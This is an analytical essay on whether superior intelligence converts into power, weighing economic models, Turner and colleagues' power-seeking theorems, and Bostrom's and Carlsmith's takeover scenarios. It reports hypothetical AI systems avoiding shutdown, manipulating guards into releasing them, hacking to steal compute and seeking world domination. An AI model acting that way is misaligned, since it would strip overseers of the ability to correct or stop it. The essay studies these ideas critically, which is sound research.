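Money, armies and laboratories are all things that people worked out how to make. A clever enough AI system could perhaps make or obtain its own, so it might not matter much that it began with none. Many arguments about AI risk rely on this idea without spelling it out. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence produced every other resource that gives people power, including tools, weapons, money and governments.
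2. Intelligence is general. The ability that lets people design a bridge also helps them plan a war or cure a disease.
3. An actor with more intelligence can therefore get more of everything else.
4. So an AI system with far more intelligence than people have could obtain whatever resources it lacked.

On this view intelligence is a master resource, both versatile and convertible.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

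The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument is narrower than the four steps above. He argued only that intelligence can produce more intelligence, so a further argument is needed to show that it can also produce money or armies.

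Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. This hopeful promise depends on the same premises as the warnings about AI risk.

In *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answers people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money. He replies that humans started with neither guns nor money and had to invent both. Human ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, he writes, and nobody watching them would have guessed that their descendants would build nuclear weapons or edit DNA. He also complains that people associate intelligence with socially inept chess grandmasters, when charm also comes from the brain.

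Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes, and argue that a system much better at both would find ways to win that people could not foresee. Nick Bostrom had earlier listed the "superpowers" such a system might have.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas can make it true by definition that intelligence produces other resources. By that definition, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* similarly asked how he would distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also describe how well someone can achieve goals. The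 remedy is to describe the resource before asking what it achieves, as with ships and euros. Intelligence here therefore means good performance on many different mental tasks, whether or not the performer gains power.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Supporters of the argument often compare humans with chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on human decisions. If such a modest difference in brains led to such a large difference in power, a similar step beyond humans might lead to another.

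The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of the human advantage comes from culture accumulated over many generations, and that a human alone is not especially good at surviving. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate the spores of a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless carefully prepared. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it without preparing it properly, and both died. They were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had inherited. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

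Henrich also draws on an experiment, published in 2007, in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on most problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Adult humans would do much better on the physical problems too, but by then other people would have been teaching them for many years.

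The timing also supports Henrich's view. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, while farming, writing and gunpowder all came in the last 12,000 or so, so human power grew enormously while brain size hardly changed. Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot isolate the effect of individual ability, because the two species also differ in language, population size and accumulated knowledge.

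Culture does not fully replace intelligence as an explanation, however, because learning a complicated technique from someone else and improving on it takes a capable brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to read or farm. Human ancestors may have crossed a threshold beyond which knowledge could accumulate. That would support the claim that intelligence produced everything else, but it would weaken the inference that another increase would have an equally large effect, because a threshold can be crossed only once.

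Another reply is that an AI system also inherits human culture. Language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, so such a system would not start out like Burke and Wills. It would have the recorded part of what the Yandruwandha know, though it might lack tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. This is a good answer to the objection that a machine would have to repeat 10,000 years of history. But the people opposing the system would have the same libraries, so inheriting culture would only remove a handicap. Any advantage would have to come from using the knowledge better, for instance by combining results from fields that no single person has time to read.

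### When only intelligence grows

Whether more intelligence brings more of everything else depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of other things. Economists describe this with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. Let I be intelligence and K all the other inputs, such as equipment, energy and data. A simple version is

Y = [0.5 Iʳ + 0.5 Kʳ]^(1/r)

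where Y is output and r measures how easily one input replaces the other. The table shows what happens when K stays at 1 and only intelligence grows.

| Intelligence (I) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = −0.1 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.69 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 17.6 | 266 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 1,024 | None |

When r is −1, a hundredfold increase in intelligence almost doubles output, and no further increase can take it past 2. Inputs like these are *complements*. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots helps little. When r is 0.5, the same hundredfold increase raises output to 30.25, and there is no ceiling. Intelligence and the other inputs are then *substitutes*, as when a chemist calculates a result that would otherwise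 take a thousand trials to find.

Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The outer two columns have elasticities of 0.5 and 2. The middle column's elasticity is about 0.91, so its inputs are complements, but its ceiling is over a thousand times the starting output. Critics who point out that intelligence has complements therefore still have to show that the ceiling is low.

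In a conflict, output matters relative to a rival's, and an AI system might start with very few resources besides intelligence. Suppose it has 100 times a state's intelligence but a tenth of its K, and the state's output is 1. If r is −1, the AI system produces 0.2, which makes it much weaker than the state, but if r is 0.5, it produces 26.6.

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu think the complementary case is closer to the truth for the economy as a whole. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) separates intelligence from what roboticists call effectors, things that act physically on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Better control of an excavator reduces wasted motion, but even perfect control cannot make it dig faster than its engine and shovel allow. Kording and Marinescu conclude that returns to intelligence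 level off when physical inputs stay fixed.

Kording and Marinescu's evidence is suggestive at best. They cite research showing that the productivity of researchers falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year even as their number rises, and a survey from late 2024 in which generative AI saved American workers about 1.4 per cent of their time. But hiring more researchers is different from having much more able ones, and the chatbots of 2024 were far less capable than the systems people worry about. They also borrowed the elasticity between labour and capital in manufacturing instead of measuring how well intelligence replaces physical inputs.

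But an intelligent system can use its output to get more equipment, so K need not stay fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI system and the state each turn 30 per cent of their output into new K every year, and that the state's intelligence grows in step with its equipment. With r at −1 and abundant intelligence, the AI system produces almost 2 units for each unit of K, so its equipment grows by nearly 60 per cent a year, against 30 per cent for the state. Starting with a tenth of the state's K, it would overtake the state's output after about eight years. So if nothing interferes, the AI system is only delayed, even when intelligence and equipment are strong complements. But eight years would give the state plenty of time to notice and seize the equipment, as the Russian government did with Khodorkovsky's oil company.

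### Can researchers replace computers?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity in research on AI itself, where Good expected the explosion. Researchers there need computing power, or compute, to run experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves over time at the rate

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

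F is research effort, which combines compute and labour much as Y combines K and I. The exponent φ is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier as algorithms improve, and below 1 if they get harder. λ accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel, and θ is a constant.

If AI systems could do everything a human researcher does, better algorithms would let a company run more of them on the same chips, so research labour would grow as A grew. If labour and compute are complements, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier researchers considered possible.

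Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A shift this large suggests that compute can replace labour, and their estimate was 2.58.

But AI models also grew, and an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using as the input the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its newest models. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The second estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would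 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate uses very weak data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, the ratio that one report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data but probably the wrong model. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of the newest AI models should not have changed the answer. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which is only just low enough to make the inputs complements, although they describe all their checks as giving similar results. In the simple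 production function above, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap output at around 300 times its starting level.

The ceiling can also rise as AI systems improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people, with an elasticity of 0.61. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks and compute is unlimited, research can reach at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − 0.61)) times what people would produce alone. That is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do nine-tenths. In this model, enabling a system to do more kinds of work can therefore increase research output much more than running more copies of it.

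### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote his essay about the benefits of AI, but he gave a careful list of what holds intelligence back. He rejected both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He listed five kinds of limit:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow and trials on human patients take years, however quickly someone plans the next experiment.
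- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow until prediction fails. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

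Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, for example by designing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment or by helping to build a larger particle accelerator. He thinks important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. One of his reasons is that scientists found the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

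A lack of talent may not fully explain the delay. Researchers worked out that CRISPR was part of an immune system only around 2005, when databases had grown enough for them to match pieces of it to virus DNA. Amodei cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a breakthrough, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. In both cases intelligence achieved a great deal, but only after other people had spent decades collecting data.

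Legal and social limits would constrain a system trying to seize power differently. Amodei assumes a well-behaved system that obeys the law, whereas a power-seeking system could skip ethics reviews and safety trials. But it would lose the cooperation that law-abiding laboratories get, and people who discovered it would try to stop it.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans, and that much smarter, faster and more numerous systems might overcome the bottlenecks he lists sooner than he expects. Amodei does expect AI to keep improving itself, but thinks those bottlenecks will limit the effect. Neither he nor the reply measures how quickly a given bottleneck would be overcome.

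Intelligence might also have a limit of its own, regardless of other inputs. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He adds that machines would still have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. How close people are to the limit must depend on the task. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but computers easily beat world champions at chess, even though people have studied the game for centuries.

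### Intelligence without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the argument's starting point in *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that people became powerful through their technology, not their biology. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and think power, rather than intelligence, matters in judging AI's effects. They also think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own, not with an unaided person, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They expect AI to spread slowly in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, as electricity and other technologies did, with people and organisations mostly keeping control.

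Yudkowsky would answer that intelligence produced the technology. That is true of humanity over thousands of years, but it doesn't follow that one system could do the same in a few years. A stronger objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI systems can use tools too. People with AI will stay ahead of AI alone only while the people contribute something. For some years, teams of humans and computers could beat the best chess computers, but today's programs gain little from a human partner.

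*AI is not normal technology* criticises a different step, the inference that AI resembles earlier technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. A change can be slow at first and still be of a new kind. The objection is fair, but slowness would still matter for risk because it would give governments and companies longer to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power also differs from Dahl's. A bulldozer greatly increases its driver's ability to change the environment without necessarily giving him power over other people. Patel, who is closer to Dahl, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he reasons better than everyone else. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor,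 but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else, rather than a single AI system to outthink them.

A reader replying to Patel's essay points out that a brilliant physicist may understand nothing about people, while an AI system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for an audience. Such a system might be very good at winning trust. But authority depends on what other people accept, and many might refuse to obey a machine however persuasive it was. They might also willingly give it authority because it had done good work for them, in which case it would gain power without outwitting anyone.

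## Do claims that superintelligence would be powerful say over whom and in what?

Baldwin considers a claim about power close to meaningless unless it specifies scope (what the actor can get others to do) and domain (which others). President Trump made such an incomplete claim at the White House on 29 September 2026. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, adding that there would probably be no second place. He did not explain what the winner could make the loser do. If China lost, it would presumably still have its nuclear weapons and rare-earth refineries.

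Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" on the same day that he ordered the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the accord, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* and Business Standard's *US AI accord* both list these commitments, and neither mentions a definition of super intelligence among them. Agencies had to apply the term to whatever they used to call AI, presumably including simple tools such as spam filters, while Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

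Researchers have been more careful, and some have tried to define intelligence or power mathematically for any goal. Such a definition might seem to remove the need to say over whom and in what a superintelligence would be powerful.

### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a job. They score an agent π as

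Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They based the weights on simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. On intelligence tests, 58 is a wrong answer, and Legg and Hutter think it should be.

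On this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence. Chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would score higher, which seems right for a measure of generality.

The measure is much less suitable for judging power. Like the comparison of a carrier group with cash, it is a weighted sum over situations, but it includes every possible situation and gives simpler ones more weight. A parliament that has to be persuaded to repeal a law is a very complicated environment. If describing it takes 1,000 bits more than describing a simple maze, its weight is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller, and an agent could fail at it completely with no noticeable effect on its score. *A Decision Theoretic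 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a justification for these weights.

The weights also depend on the programming language, or technically on the choice of reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, with invented numbers for both. Agent X earns 1 in the maze and 0 at cards, while agent Y earns 0.2 in the maze and 1 at cards. In a language that takes 2 bits to describe the maze and 6 to describe the card game, X scores 0.25 and Y about 0.07. In a language that has a short command for card games, and takes 6 bits for the maze and 2 for the card game, X scores about 0.02 and Y about 0.25.

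Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that strategy almost the highest possible score. For doing nothing, this can be a machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent is inactive, but gives no further reward once the agent acts. The choice of machine can also lower an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest score on its own reference machine, can score below 0.01 on another where some agents score above 0.99.

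Such machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that programs for the chosen machine translate easily into programs for some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The result shows that the scores have no meaning until someone has chosen the weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them. It doesn't show that a sensible version of the measure would rate doing nothing as highly intelligent.

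### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided they never check the same place twice. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning from examples. Both sets of results are called *no-free-lunch theorems*.

Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. After 00, a sensible program might guess 0 and a perverse one 1, but each guess is right for one of the two possible strings, 000 and 001, and wrong for the other. The same is true after 01, 10 and 11, so every possible program is right for exactly four of the eight strings.

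Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume all problems are equally likely, which their measure of intelligence does not. A more general reply is that real-world problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Nearly all long strings of digits have no patterns, but weather, diseases and people's habits have many, so a method that finds patterns can outperform its rivals at thousands of real tasks.

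The reply is correct, and the theorems do not rule out superintelligence. However, the reply covers only problems with a structure the system can learn. This matters in a conflict because an opponent can sometimes remove the structure on purpose, as when an army draws lots to decide its patrol routes. If a bank chooses a ten-digit code by rolling dice, a genius and a fool have the same one-in-ten-billion chance of guessing it on the first try. The dice protect the bank only against guessing, since the genius might still find a flaw in the lock or talk the manager into revealing the code.

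### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power instead of intelligence. Their measure applies to an agent's position, and asks how well a perfect planner starting there could do, on average, across many different goals. For a position s,

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a goal, which assigns a reward to every position. E is the average over goals drawn from some distribution D. V*(s) is the highest total reward a planner could expect from position s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts R(s) because the planner has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front puts the answer on the scale of a single reward.

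Suppose every goal gives each position a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays that way for ever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move somewhere else and remain there gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With nine places to choose from, the average is 9/10. This fits the ordinary idea that money is power because it leaves many options open.

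But the numbers depend on D. D is a list of ends with a weight for each, so choosing it amounts to choosing a scope. If D contains only the goal of being switched off, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and a position from which the agent can never be switched off has a POWER of 0.

Turner and colleagues point out this sensitivity and respond by counting the ways rewards can be assigned. With three positions, the dead end and two others between which the agent can choose, three different rewards can be assigned in six ways. The dead end gets the highest reward in only two of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that in many environments where an agent can be switched off, most goals make avoiding shutdown the best choice.

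The count treats every assignment as equally likely. Anyone who dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems because the world's problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems should be just as wary of assuming that goals are drawn that way. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

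The definition also doesn't specify a domain, because it treats other people as part of the environment. A hermit with a well-stocked cabin and a good map could have high POWER without influencing anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that perfect planners tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but they don't formally explain when this happens.

A bigger limitation for the question of fungibility is that the main definition assumes perfect planning from every position. We can therefore use it to compare two positions, but not to compare two minds in the same position or work out how much more a cleverer agent would achieve. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory to many imperfect ways of making decisions. This makes the results more relevant to real systems, but they still describe which options such systems tend to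 choose, not whether the systems would get their way against opposition.

### What the informal claims specify

Nick Bostrom gave more detail than most in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six tasks at which an AI system might far surpass people, and called the corresponding abilities superpowers: intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He described some uses of each. For example, a system skilled in social manipulation might persuade its guards to let it out or a government to adopt a policy, and one skilled in hacking might steal computing power or money. Bostrom gave these uses at least a rough scope and domain, but no probabilities or times.

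Bostrom also argued that one superpower can yield the others. A system good at intelligence amplification could improve itself until it had the rest, and a good strategist could manoeuvre human programmers into improving it. This claim about convertibility is stronger the more attempts the system gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has three independent ways to gain a new superpower, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. If it can try all three, the chance that at least one works is about 66 per cent, but if its developers would shut it down after one failure, the chance is 30 per cent.

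Bostrom's most ambitious concept is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. This meets Baldwin's demand for a scope and a domain, since it covers everything and everyone. But the claim is so demanding that doing well on average across many situations would not establish it, because a single state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons might prevent domination. Bostrom recognised that an agent's influence depends on its abilities relative to those of its opponents, so the size of the lead is essential.

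*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) says a system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He uses "intelligence" for abilities such as planning and learning, not for achieving objectives, so intelligent agents aren't powerful by definition. But anyone who calls a system advanced in his sense has already assumed that its skills bring power. The definition is also limited to today's world, and brilliant military strategy would confer less power if every army had it.

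Carlsmith then states his main claim precisely enough that it could be proved false: by 2070, AI systems that plan and understand how power works would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. He is also cautious about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

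In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and mentions dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

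| Claim | Actor | Target | Behaviour or outcome | Means | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | An AI system far better than people at one of six tasks | Guards, governments, computer networks and others | Differs by task, such as releasing the system | The six abilities | Partly stated |
| Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage | A single project or AI system | Everyone | Complete domination | Technology and other advantages | A large enough lead over rivals |
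| Carlsmith | AI systems with advanced capability that plan and understand power | Nearly all of humanity | Permanent loss of power | Research, strategy, engineering, persuasion | People build and deploy such systems by 2070 |
| October 2025 statement | AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Humanity | From obsolescence to extinction | Not stated | Development before it is known to be safe |
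| Trump, quoted by IANS | Whoever "wins" | The loser | Not stated | Not stated | A race with one winner |

Most of the claims in the table are not meaningless by Baldwin's standard, because all but Trump's name a target and an outcome. They are much vaguer about the steps in between, such as which people would have to obey, sell or ignore what is happening, and why they would. A short public statement can't be expected to explain those steps, especially when its signatories probably disagree about them.

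### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky rejects the demand for those steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he points out that someone can be confident a chess champion will beat an amateur without being able to predict the champion's moves. An amateur who could always predict them would play at the champion's level. On this view, it is unreasonable to ask a critic of AI to describe exactly how a far more intelligent system would win.

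Chess ratings show how well this kind of prediction can work. Under the Elo system, which gives each player a number based on past results, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nobody needs to know which opening either player prefers.

But this prediction already has a scope and a domain, which are winning at chess and a particular opponent. It doesn't imply that the champion could beat the amateur at tennis or persuade him to lend his car. The chess reply is a good reason not to insist on knowing the means, but it doesn't affect Baldwin's other requirements. Someone who doesn't know how a superintelligence would get out of a particular computer can still reasonably say that it would. Saying that it would be powerful, without knowing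 over whom or in what, leaves out the domain and scope as well as the means.

Outside games, a prediction based on skill also depends on the sides having comparable resources, or on the cleverer side having enough of them. Chess players start with equal forces, but even a perfect player left with only a king can at best draw. An AI system might start with far fewer resources than a government, though it might have many if it controlled important computer networks.

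Chess also has fixed rules that stop a losing amateur from taking back a move or using force, whereas a government facing a hostile AI system could cut off its electricity, pass a law against it or bomb its data centres. Yudkowsky would probably answer that looser rules favour the more intelligent side, because it will think of more of the options that nobody has listed. Legg and Hutter give this some support by observing that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. General ability is worth more when the rules can change, but so are other resources, such as the police and soldiers that a government can use in a real conflict but not in a chess game.

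Chess also has a record of many finished games between players who were trying to win, and Elo ratings are based on it. No such record exists for AI systems against governments, but one could exist for narrower contests. For example, a company could let an AI system try, with permission, to persuade its staff to reveal their passwords a few hundred times. It could then predict fairly well whether the next attempt would succeed, without knowing what the system would write.

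Financial trading is a contest with a long record and fairly stable rules. Outsiders do not know why the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, makes the trades it does, but anyone who had bet each year that it would make money would have done very well. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman put its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 per cent a year before fees. Yet the firm limits the fund to roughly $10 billion, because much larger trades would move prices against it. Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which manage more money and hold their investments for longer. In 2020, when Medallion made one of its largest gains, the biggest of these funds lost about a fifth of its value.

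## How general is human cognitive ability as a source of success?

James Simons was a codebreaker and a mathematics professor before he became a trader and founded Renaissance Technologies, where he preferred to hire scientists rather than people from finance. His fortune later made him one of the largest donors in American politics. His career is selective evidence that general ability works almost anywhere, because he is famous for having succeeded and nobody keeps a list of the mathematicians who lost their savings in the markets. Economists and psychologists have less selective evidence, from large numbers of workers, conscripts and schoolchildren.

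### Skills a worker can take elsewhere

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) treats training as an investment that pays off in later output, and sets out the theory behind a distinction economists still use between *general* and *specific* human capital. General human capital, such as the ability to read a balance sheet, makes a worker more productive at many employers. Specific human capital, such as a mechanic's knowledge of which machine in a factory jams in wet weather, makes a worker more productive at only one.

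Whether training is general or specific affects who pays for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker's output is worth 100 a day and training raises this to 120. If the training is general, rival firms will offer her up to 120, so her employer has to match them and gets no return. If it is specific, rivals will offer only 100, so her employer can pay her 110 and keep 10. Becker concluded that in a competitive labour market workers pay for their own general training, often by accepting low wages while they learn. Earlier economists had wanted governments to subsidise training at work, according to *Beyond Becker* (1999).

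A skill can be general in Becker's sense and still be useful for only one task. Thousands of firms want people who can drive a lorry, but all for the same task. In the terms used to analyse power, such a skill has a wide domain and a narrow scope.

The labour market also affects how general a skill is. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that firms may pay for general training if changing jobs is difficult enough. When a trained worker cannot easily find another firm that will pay what she is now worth, her employer keeps part of the gain from training, and a skill that many firms could use becomes, in practice, specific to her employer.

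Lazear (2009), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, went further and supposed that all skills are general but that firms give them different weights. Programming, economics and accounting are each useful to many firms, but perhaps only one firm wants somebody trained in all three. In a version with two skills, a worker's output is

wA + (1 − w)B

where A and B are her levels of the two skills and w is the weight her firm gives the first. A worker with A at 10 and B at 2 produces 8.4 at a firm where w is 0.8, but only 5.2 at a firm where w is 0.4. A colleague with 7 of each produces 7 at both. The specialist's skills are as general as her colleague's, yet she loses over a third of her output by moving. How much she stands to lose depends on how many other firms are hiring, since in a large market one of them probably uses weights close to those of her present employer.

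German data on people who changed occupation suggest that skills are moderately portable. *How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) compares occupations by the tasks that people do in them. It finds that workers mostly move to occupations with similar tasks, and that their moves are between more similar occupations as they gain experience. Skill at particular tasks, which a worker can take to any occupation that uses them, accounted for up to 52 per cent of wage growth. Gathmann and Schönberg conclude that skills are more portable than economists had thought. Skills are still worth more in similar occupations, so experience as a baker is more useful to someone who becomes a cook than to someone who becomes an estate agent.

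### What mental tests have in common

Skills like these come from training and experience. Psychologists have mostly studied the capacity to learn and reason, which might underlie them. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even subjects as different as French and music. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests. For example, people with big vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at picturing rotated shapes.

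Spearman explained the pattern with a single *general factor*, usually called g, which contributes to every test alongside abilities specific to that test. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with g. For example, if vocabulary correlates with g at 0.8 and arithmetic at 0.7, the two should correlate with each other at 0.56. In a varied set of tests, g typically accounts for a little under half of the variance in people's scores.

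The correlations do not prove that g is a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if each test draws on a large random sample of small, independent abilities, because any two samples will overlap. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, that abilities help one another to develop in childhood, as when a good vocabulary makes it easier to follow a mathematics lesson. This matters for the idea of intelligence as a master resource. If Spearman was right, somebody could in principle increase one ability and benefit everywhere, whereas on Thomson's account, improving a few of the small abilities would help with only a few tests.

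Mental tests also leave out much of what makes people effective. People who score high aren't necessarily charming, even though charm comes from the brain, as Yudkowsky rightly says. The Finnish army gives conscripts a cognitive test and 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reports a correlation of 0.41 between the two scores, so the cognitive score accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the personality score.

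### Test scores and job performance

In a 1998 review of 85 years of research on hiring, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Most people in the field accepted this estimate for about twenty years. It came from Hunter's earlier analysis of more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs, and it applied to jobs of medium complexity. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled work.

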